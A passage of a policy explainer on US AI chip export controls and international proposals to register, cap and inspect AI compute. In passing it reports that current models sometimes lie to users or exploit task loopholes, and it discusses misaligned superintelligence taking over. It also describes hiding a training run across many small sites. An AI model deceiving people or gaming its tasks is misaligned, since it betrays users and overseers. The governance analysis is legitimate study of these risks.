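Other companies may have done better since. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. A cluster of that size could have enough computing power. If each chip were half as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak, the cluster could finish the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run from the earlier example in about 116 days. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would take much less time. Hugging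 Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that companies have started using Chinese chips for training as well as inference.

### Did the controls backfire?

Jensen Huang and other critics argue that the controls help China develop its own chips faster. When Alibaba can't buy from Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Those sales pay for research, and Alibaba's engineers report faults in the software. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could eventually make Huawei's CANN software competitive, much as American AI companies helped to improve Nvidia's CUDA.

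The Chinese market has changed as the critics predicted. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper and excluding smuggled chips. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (June 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate sales of AI servers. Analysts cited in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market.

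Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan made chips a priority a year later. According to the IFP, an American think tank, Beijing would probably create demand for Chinese chips, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure, even if the United States sold freely. China's handling of the H200 in 2026 supports this view.

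The IFP also argues that Chinese companies can't meet the demand they already have, because the US and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. This is a strong reply for now, because if Huawei already sells everything it can make, another order from Alibaba doesn't produce more memory or a better lithography machine. But a guaranteed market gives CXMT and SMIC a reason to build factories, which take years to affect output. Epoch AI calculates that, under an optimistic assumption about China's memory industry, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times as many as in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output for 2028.

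The controls have also affected what Huawei develops. Since SMIC can't make transistors much smaller, Huawei plans to stack layers of them, with the first stacked Ascend chip due in 2030. China can still import most of the machines needed to join the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

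*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, models the choice between selling AI chips to China and restricting sales. It estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies, including the compute those companies rent.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
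| Enforce the controls strictly and stop H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The argument that controls backfire is strongest if controls make China's chip output grow quickly and a looser policy would keep it slow. Even then, in Rhodium's scenarios, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, and strict controls would give it a larger lead in 2027 than a looser policy would. On these estimates, the controls would leave the United States worse off only if they sped up China's chip industry more than Rhodium's optimistic case assumes, or if the harm came after 2030. These are only projections, but no one has yet measured an effect large enough to support the argument.

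### The cost to American companies

Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 is the clearest single cost. Nvidia recovered a little of it the following quarter, when it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and released $180 million it had set aside. According to Geopolitechs, it sold none in China that quarter, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Its data-centre compute revenue was still 50% higher than a year earlier.

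Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. If China still provided a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Nvidia would have earned about $21.5 billion there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, nine times what it earned there from licensed Hopper chips. The difference overstates the loss, because Nvidia sold other customers chips it might have sold to China. The loss will be higher if supply catches up with demand, because by then many Chinese companies may have moved their software to Huawei's chips and have little reason to move it back.

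American equipment makers lose business where their foreign rivals face weaker rules. For example, stacking chips requires etching deep vertical holes for the connections between layers. According to Epoch AI, the controls cover the machines that Lam Research of California makes for this step, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Chinese factories can therefore buy from Tokyo Electron instead.

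## Why regulate AI chips internationally?

The United States uses export controls to stay ahead of China in AI. Advocates of international regulation have a different worry, that very capable AI could do great harm whoever builds it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause severe harm across borders.
2. No state can limit this danger alone, because others may go ahead.
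3. Of everything that AI developers need, chips are the easiest for governments to control.
4. So states should control chips jointly.

The case for international regulation is incomplete without the premise, often unstated, that joint limits would prevent more harm than they cause. Several of the best objections dispute that premise and have little to do with chips.

### The danger, and why one state can't limit it

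Misuse is the most familiar danger. Someone could use a model to break into computer networks or design a pathogen, and the victims could be anywhere. Another danger is that AI could weaken military deterrence and give states a reason to strike first, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

The main concern of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is loss of control. MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. A model's behaviour comes from training, which sets billions of parameters automatically, and nobody can tell from those parameters how the model will act in a new situation. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers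 try to prevent it. MIRI's researchers expect that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity.

In a 2023 survey, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. These answers are opinions rather than measurements of the risk, but they show that the worry is common in the field.

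Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is consistent with the lag of 3 to 10 months found in tests of open models. If both the United States and China paused, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The six-month figure probably understates what an American pause would achieve. Chinese developers have caught up partly by training on the answers of American models, and after drawing level they would have much less compute and no better models to copy. Even so, few governments would pause because of this argument.

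An AI company that expects its rivals to continue development loses income by stopping and hardly reduces the danger. Companies could therefore all carry on even if they would all prefer a general halt. An agreement can change this only if each party can see that the others are complying, so advocates look for something inspectors can count, such as AI chips.

### Four properties of chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with a model's other inputs and with the finished model, rating each on four properties.

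| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large-scale compute takes up space and power, so it is easier to detect than a new algorithm, which can fit in an email. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 MW, and its cooling equipment shows up in satellite images.

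AI chips are excludable because a chip can only be in one place and a supplier can refuse to deliver it. By contrast, once a developer publishes a model's weights, any number of people can copy them.

An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed, but there is no comparable unit for a researcher's skill. The supply chain is also concentrated, since nearly every AI chip depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

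These ratings seem right for big clusters but too generous for small quantities. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times the lower end, which suggests that chips are harder to detect than the ratings imply. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from regulation.

Governments should regulate the building of models and not only their use. A finished model runs on a few chips, so nobody could find every copy, and thieves or hostile states can run stolen ones. The harm also need not be proportional to the number of copies, since one user with one copy could design a pathogen and send the design to others. The training run is therefore the best point to intervene.

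The paper's 19 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which chip policies would be desirable. The four properties they describe show that governments could regulate large clusters, but don't establish whether doing so would be a good idea.

### What one country's export controls can't do

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, build the strongest models, and need no export licence to buy chips at home. If the danger comes from the most capable models, US export controls do not address its main source.

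The controls also make evasion profitable, and the Chinese government has little reason to stop people from smuggling chips in. A treaty wouldn't end smuggling, because chips would still be scarce for anyone who wanted to break it, but it would commit the Chinese government to helping catch smugglers.

The controls also help Chinese chipmakers. Each new factory these companies build makes the supply chain less concentrated, so a long period of national controls could make a later international agreement harder to enforce.

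Finally, the controls give Chinese developers no incentive to be cautious. BIS considers the chip's speed, the buyer's ownership and the intended use. A company in Hangzhou that tested its models thoroughly and declined to release a dangerous one would face the same presumption of denial for Blackwell chips as a reckless competitor. Under an international agreement, governments could offer access to chips in exchange for restraint. Scher and colleagues would keep export controls, but use them against states that stay outside the agreement.

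### Better algorithms

A limit on compute weakens every year because developers learn to get the same result with less of it. They improve the network's design, the training method or, often, the data.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given AI performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that it halved about every eight months (90% confidence interval 2 to 22 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The highest serious estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers only how quickly developers match a capability that somebody already has.

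The 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in the earlier example takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days. The table shows how long it would be before a smaller cluster could train an equally capable model in the same time, if each rate held.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Until 1,000 H100s are enough | Until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 6.6 years | 12.6 years |
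| 2.8 times (Ho and colleagues) | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2 years | 3.8 years |
| 60 times (MIRI's high estimate) | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

No government could reliably find 16 chips. So on these figures, chip limits could keep such a model out of reach of small groups for two to twelve years.

Two things suggest that the true period is towards the longer end. First, followers catch up quickly in large part by learning from a leader's model, and a joint limit would hold back the leader too. Second, some gains in efficiency seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress made training perhaps only 20 times more efficient for models trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the difference comes from the switch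 to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with compute. If that pattern holds, governments that cap the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. But the experiments were small, and the researchers extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress at small scale. They trained models with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, combining the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it another 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. They think the newer model designs were mainly valuable for making very large training runs possible, which again suggests that big clusters still matter.

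The latest evidence points the other way, though it is hard to interpret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how well they predict text they haven't seen, after the first stage of training and before any later refinement. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction.

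In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.156 means that the probability the model gives to the right token rises by about 17% on average, since e<sup>0.156</sup> ≈ 1.17. At the old rate, this probability rose by about 2% a year.

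None of this shows how much compute each model took. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from better algorithms and how much from bigger training runs. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, with larger runs and a backlog of research. In that case, a chip limit would have prevented part of the fall. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If efficiency explains most of the fall, the lower rows of the table become more likely.

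Progress could also speed up because AI does the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips and no more human researchers. For that to happen, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough, which it probably does. Each doubling of all the research done so far must also at least double the work that automated researchers get out of a chip. Tadepalli estimates that it produces 1.07 doublings, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations.

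So under this model, either answer is about equally likely, and which one is right depends mostly on the same uncertain rate of efficiency gains. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and training. Governments could create a shortage of these chips, which might stop the acceleration.

Scher and colleagues accept that chip limits wouldn't be enough, so they would also restrict some research on algorithms. This would be a much greater burden, because it would affect universities everywhere, while a limit on large clusters affects perhaps a few dozen companies. Algorithms are also among the hardest inputs to detect or withhold.

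Better algorithms limit how long regulating chips would be useful, but they don't defeat the case for it. Four years of delay could be valuable, though much less so if researchers didn't use the time to learn how to make AI safe.

### Training at many sites

A developer could try to hide a large training run by spreading it over many small data centres. The slow links between them are the main obstacle. Over the 10-gigabit connection in the earlier example, sending the weights of a trillion-parameter model takes about 27 minutes. If a training step took 10 seconds and the sites had to exchange that much data after every step, the run would take about 160 times as long.

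Sites training a model together don't have to exchange results after every step. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites would wait 27 minutes after every 83 minutes of training, and the run would take only a third longer.

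Spreading chips across many sites is a serious problem for any rule that limits only the size of a single cluster. It is less of a problem for a rule that limits or tracks the chips themselves, because the developer still needs about as many of them. A hundred sites with 1,000 H100s each contain 100,000 H100s, and somebody has to buy them from a handful of manufacturers. Each site would use only about 1.4 MW and be harder to spot, so inspectors would have to rely more on sales records than on satellites.

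### More compute for inference

Developers increasingly improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. They can also adapt an existing model to a new purpose, typically with less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A rule that covers only large training runs would miss both. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because of better hardware.

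Large-scale inference still needs many chips. By the earlier calculation, an H100 can produce up to 14,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. If it reaches a tenth of that in practice, it could run 28 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, 16 chips could run about 450 copies, and 100,000 chips could run 2.8 million.

Governments that controlled chips could prevent someone from secretly running millions of automated researchers or hackers, but not from running a few hundred. They also couldn't do much about models that anyone can already download. These limits are a good reason not to regulate training alone.

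### Crude thresholds

Most proposals would regulate training runs that use more than a set number of operations. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain for this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

She has a point, because a small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that translates novels. Fixed thresholds also cover more and more models as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2028. Regulators would then have to examine many models that are no longer near the frontier, while efficient new ones fell below the thresholds.

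Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute alongside other tools, including tests of what a model can do. The advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test yet.

No single measure better than compute has turned up. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, and go past each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, welcomes shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but points out that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o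 and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Compute covers both stages, if regulators count both. Hooker's criticism rules out a threshold that nobody ever revises, but an agreement can allow its thresholds to be revised.

### Science, poorer countries and power

Most academic work would be well below any likely limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is strict enough to rule out another DeepSeek V3, but reaching even that limit takes 1,000 H100s about a month. Those chips would cost about $31 million at their 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16, which few university laboratories could afford. The bigger loss to science would be the models that nobody built, including any that could have helped to find drugs or materials, and that loss is very hard to estimate.

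Limits could also freeze the current distribution of chips. Countries outside the United States and China together have only about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022. The government of Kenya or Bangladesh might reasonably ask why it should accept a cap before it has built anything. Sastry and colleagues note that control over chips could also be used to redistribute them, and an agreement could reserve some for poorer countries. The countries that have the chips now would have to agree, and they have shown little sign of wanting to.

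People on different sides of the debate worry about concentrated power. Officials who can decide which data centres may run would have great influence over companies, researchers and other governments, and would learn a good deal about private and commercial computing. In the MIRI proposal, the governing council would start with two members, the United States and China. Each could check the other, but that would do little to protect a Chinese dissident or a Brazilian start-up.

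Compute is already concentrated in five American companies without a treaty, though, so rejecting one wouldn't make access equal. Someone who fears concentrated power also has reason to fear an unregulated race, particularly if the winner ends up with a superintelligence. These objections could justify rejecting a badly designed agreement, but whether they justify rejecting every agreement depends on how much danger an agreement would remove.

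### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should focus on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that when computer worms began to spread over the internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies patched their software faster, paid outsiders to report flaws and used automated tools to find weaknesses before attackers did. The paper suggests that governments could defend against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had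 used AI.

They also doubt that non-proliferation can work for AI, because they see no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to control open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, a society that had relied on restriction would be unprepared.

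Chips are a bottleneck for developing new AI capabilities but not for using existing ones, so the comparison with uranium only partly holds. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, while a model needs many chips only once, for training, and each copy needs very few to run.

The "few months" argument is weaker against joint limits than against export controls. The few months are how long followers take to match a leader who keeps advancing. If the leader stopped too, the followers could close the gap, but they would need large clusters of their own to go further. But nobody has tried joint limits, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the restrictions would have to get more intrusive as training got cheaper.

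The case for resilience is strongest on misuse, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers and learn from each failure. It is much weaker on loss of control, because a society can't recover from a disaster that ends its ability to respond. Better defenses for hospitals and power grids would be worth paying for with or without chip limits, since those limits don't remove models already in circulation. That is a good reason not to rely on chip regulation alone, but relying on resilience instead would also require believing that loss of control is very unlikely.

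### Doubts about the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology. They expect it to spread through the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulators. One critic replies in *AI is not normal technology* that a technology isn't necessarily normal just because its effects are gradual at first. That seems correct, but the critic also wants the West to keep control of AI, so even someone who finds AI uniquely dangerous may prefer winning the AI race over agreeing to a joint limit.

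The case for an international agreement depends on how much it would reduce the chance of human extinction. Advocates sometimes leave this out when they argue that governments must act because a 10% chance is obviously unacceptable. If the chance is 10% and a few years of delay would let researchers bring it down to 8%, that reduction would justify enormous sacrifices. If the chance is 0.1% and the delay reduces it by the same proportion, the benefit is a hundred times smaller, but the world still loses the same medicines and gives inspectors the same new powers.

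The argument for joint limits fails if the danger is small enough or a delay wouldn't reduce it, even if chips are easy to count. The technical objections alone would defeat it only if efficiency improved so fast that an agreement would be obsolete before it took effect, which would require a rate close to MIRI's figure of 60-fold a year.

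## What would international regulation of chips and compute contain?

International regulation could apply when companies make AI chips, buy them, install them in data centres, or use them to train or run models. Most published proposals cover several of these stages. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that many measures recur. Seven would keep a register of where chips are, but only two would limit global chip production.

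Two proposals are especially detailed. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban large training runs everywhere. The other proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It tells a fictional story of the years to 2040, but the AI Futures Project recommends the deal at its centre, in which the United States and China slow AI development together and inspect each other's data centres.

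### Making chips

The simplest measure is reporting. Foundries, memory makers and packaging companies would tell an international body what they produce and where they send it. Comparing their reports would expose some discrepancies. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a packaging company that received 6 million stacks but reported only 800,000 H200s would have to account for the other 1.2 million stacks.

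Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each chip from the foundry until someone installs it in a declared data centre. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but every sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. China could therefore stop ASML from selling a machine to an American factory. The rule for equipment is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones long after its government has left the agreement.

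The draft would also allow a yearly limit on chip production, set high enough to replace old chips and modestly expand the total stock. If the world had about 44 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and each lasted five years, replacing them would take about 9 million a year. Nvidia alone was expected to ship 23 million in 2026, so the limit could cut output by more than half.

AI services would then cost more or have longer queues. Phones and laptops would be less affected, because inspectors can recognise an AI chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. People buying these devices might gain if memory makers had more capacity left for ordinary memory. People in countries outside the agreement would fare worse, because members would need the international body's authorisation to sell them ordinary chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, including the processors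 in most phones and laptops.

Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide. This could be expensive. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so after a five-year freeze the same calculation would take about five times as much electricity as it would have if that trend had continued.

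### Owning chips

Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its larger clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips, even within one country, would need approval and have to give two weeks' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

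Plan A starts with much larger owners. In the scenario, which reaches this stage in 2029, companies first declare purchases of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (Hamamoto 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). Within a year, the governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute. That share is about 2,800 H100-equivalents in the scenario, but it would have been about 440 in mid-2026. Because the threshold rises with the world total, it doesn't gradually draw in smaller owners.

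In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, compares these rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, yet the pills remain cheap. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent. He concedes that the medicine rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. A start-up waiting for permission to move its servers could have similar trouble.

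Alexander also points out that the Trump administration adopted comparable rules in January 2026, including checks on customers' customers. But those rules apply to chips sold to China, while an international register would also cover an American company buying chips for use in the United States.

### Housing chips

A cluster limit sets how many chips someone may keep outside a declared, monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster exceeds the limit if it has more computing speed than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 GB. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or have network links faster than 25 gigabits a second.

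That is stricter than it sounds, because one server with eight B200s has a total processing performance of 8 × 36,000 = 288,000, more than the roughly 253,000 of 16 H100s. A hospital that owned one such server would have to put it in a declared data centre and use it over a network. Many organisations already rent computing power this way, so the inconvenience would often be small, but a hospital might have good reasons to keep patients' data in its own building.

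Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would have continuous access, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks.

Chips could also enforce a cluster limit themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) favours controls built into the hardware. In one design it describes, each chip can connect only to other chips on an approved list. Another design lets a chip perform a set amount of work before its owner needs fresh permission. Even owners who had broken no rule would then depend on whoever grants that permission.

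In Plan A, data centres would need government licences and strong protection against hackers, and eventually either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely. The verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. For a site like the original Colossus, with $7 billion of hardware, that would be $7 million to $70 million.

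The plan's stranger suggestion is that each power build its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, neither country could use the compute it had gained in the meantime to race ahead. But customers in both countries would depend on foreign data centres that a political crisis could disable overnight.

### Using chips

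The least restrictive rule on the use of compute is registration. *Keep the Future Human* proposes requiring it for training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and banning runs above 10<sup>27</sup>.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer seeking approval would have to show the international body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. The body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

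By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft would let people keep using these models, but would limit any further training of them to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

A limit on training compute also needs a rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a larger model's answers. Aguirre would count the compute used to produce those answers, including the compute used to train the larger model, unless a person had significantly changed the material in between. This would keep developers from using distillation to get around the limit. But read literally, the rule could also put a hobbyist over the limit for training a tiny model on a thousand unedited chatbot answers.

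Rules on inference would affect ordinary users most directly. *The Closing Window* (2026), a restatement of the MIRI regime, argues that governments would have to monitor inference if someone created a catastrophically dangerous model. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or allow chips to run only approved models. Scher and colleagues considered such measures largely unnecessary in 2025, but they are harder to reject now that anyone can download a Chinese model that can build complete cyberattack tools.

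AI companies already screen some conversations. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report the attacker's account to the authorities, and the company decided not to, according to reports quoted by Astral Codex Ten. An inference rule could require such screening and let governments influence what companies look for. Plan A would keep customers' use of AI private.

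People could still use existing chatbots under a training ban, but they would have to wait for better ones. The AI industry could remain large, since *Keep the Future Human* points out that companies would need huge amounts of specialised hardware for smaller models even with Aguirre's caps. Plan A would stop companies from releasing the weights of new models after 2030. They would publish their research instead, which would help a rival company with its own data centre but not someone who wants to run a model privately at home.

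### Proposals to halt, license or track

**Halting.** Scher and colleagues want their ban to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The international body could exempt projects it considered safe, such as those in medicine or self-driving cars, even if they exceeded the training limit.

*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in 2024, proposes 20 years without superintelligence. Governments would ban AI with certain abilities, such as improving AI, and license other advanced work. A single international laboratory could go beyond the limits on everyone else. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, earlier helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which relied on one compute limit for everyone.

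*A Narrow Path* also expects national regulators to be largely independent of politicians. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* doubts this would work in China, citing the country's record in regulating technology, finance and energy. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by having foreign inspectors approve training runs themselves.

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. It would allow the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run from the earlier example and stop only the next step up in scale.

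**Licensing.** *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring developers above a compute threshold to pass audits of their models, security and management. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes using chips to reward good behaviour. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that stay out of the race, and keep chips from states that might undercut them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Belfield combines similar elements, including a Secure Chips Agreement and an international AI agency.

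These proposals would let a company keep building more powerful models if it met the conditions. Their effect therefore depends on whether auditors can recognise a dangerous model, and advocates of a halt doubt that they can.

Under Plan A, all new training stops for the first year while each side counts the other's chips. The governments then license more capable models step by step, under a ceiling that they raise together, and pause again in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts.

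**Tracking.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments keep chips from terrorists and hostile states by licensing and recording chip transfers, inspecting buyers, and using functions built into the chips to detect smuggling. It sets no limit on training. The great powers would instead restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any rival that tried to achieve dominance through AI.

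| Proposal | Limit on training | Who decides | How they enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, approval from 10<sup>22</sup> | United States and China, by consensus | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licences under an international ceiling | An international commission and national regulators | Refusal or loss of a licence, shutdown mechanisms |
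| Aguirre | Ban above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, registration above 10<sup>25</sup> | Governments, coordinated by agreement | Controls in the chips, legal liability |
| Plan A | A ceiling that rises over time | United States and China, later with others | Remote shutdown, destruction of new data centres |
| *Chips for Peace* | National safety rules | Member states | Denial of chips to outsiders |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None | Each government | Export licences, inspections, threat of sabotage |

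Plan A and the MIRI draft both treat unrestrained development as very dangerous, but they differ on how long a halt should last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that arms agreements tend to collapse within a few decades, and that a hidden project or better technology would eventually defeat this one. It concludes that the world should use the time before then to build AI that can help with alignment research. Scher and colleagues object to plans of this kind because AI good enough to solve alignment may already be too dangerous to build.

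Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under the plan and a 25% chance if developers race. He has little confidence in the exact figures, and according to Hamamoto, his table has no estimate for an indefinite halt. The estimates support Plan A over a race but don't help a government choose between Plan A and MIRI's agreement.

### A university, a start-up and a frontier company

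Suppose a university group has one server with eight H100s, a start-up has 512, and a frontier company has 100,000. The table shows how the MIRI draft would apply to each, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier training example.

| | University group | Start-up | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 8 | 512 | 100,000 |
| Declared data centre required | No | Yes | Yes |
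| Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where approval begins | 36 days | 14 hours | 4 minutes |
| Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where the ban begins | 10 years | 57 days | 7 hours |

With 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, all these times would be about 2.5 times shorter.

The university group could train a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens without asking for permission. Training would require 6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and take about 30 days on its server. But if two other groups in the same building each had a similar server, the 24 chips together would exceed the cluster limit.

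The start-up would need approval for almost any model it trained from scratch. With approval, it could train one the size of Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, in about 41 days. Inspectors from the American and Chinese governments might see its code and data. They could not take copies, but they could remember what they read. Adapting an existing model would be much easier, because the start-up could train a 70-billion-parameter model on another 24 billion tokens before it needed approval, which is more than most companies would want.

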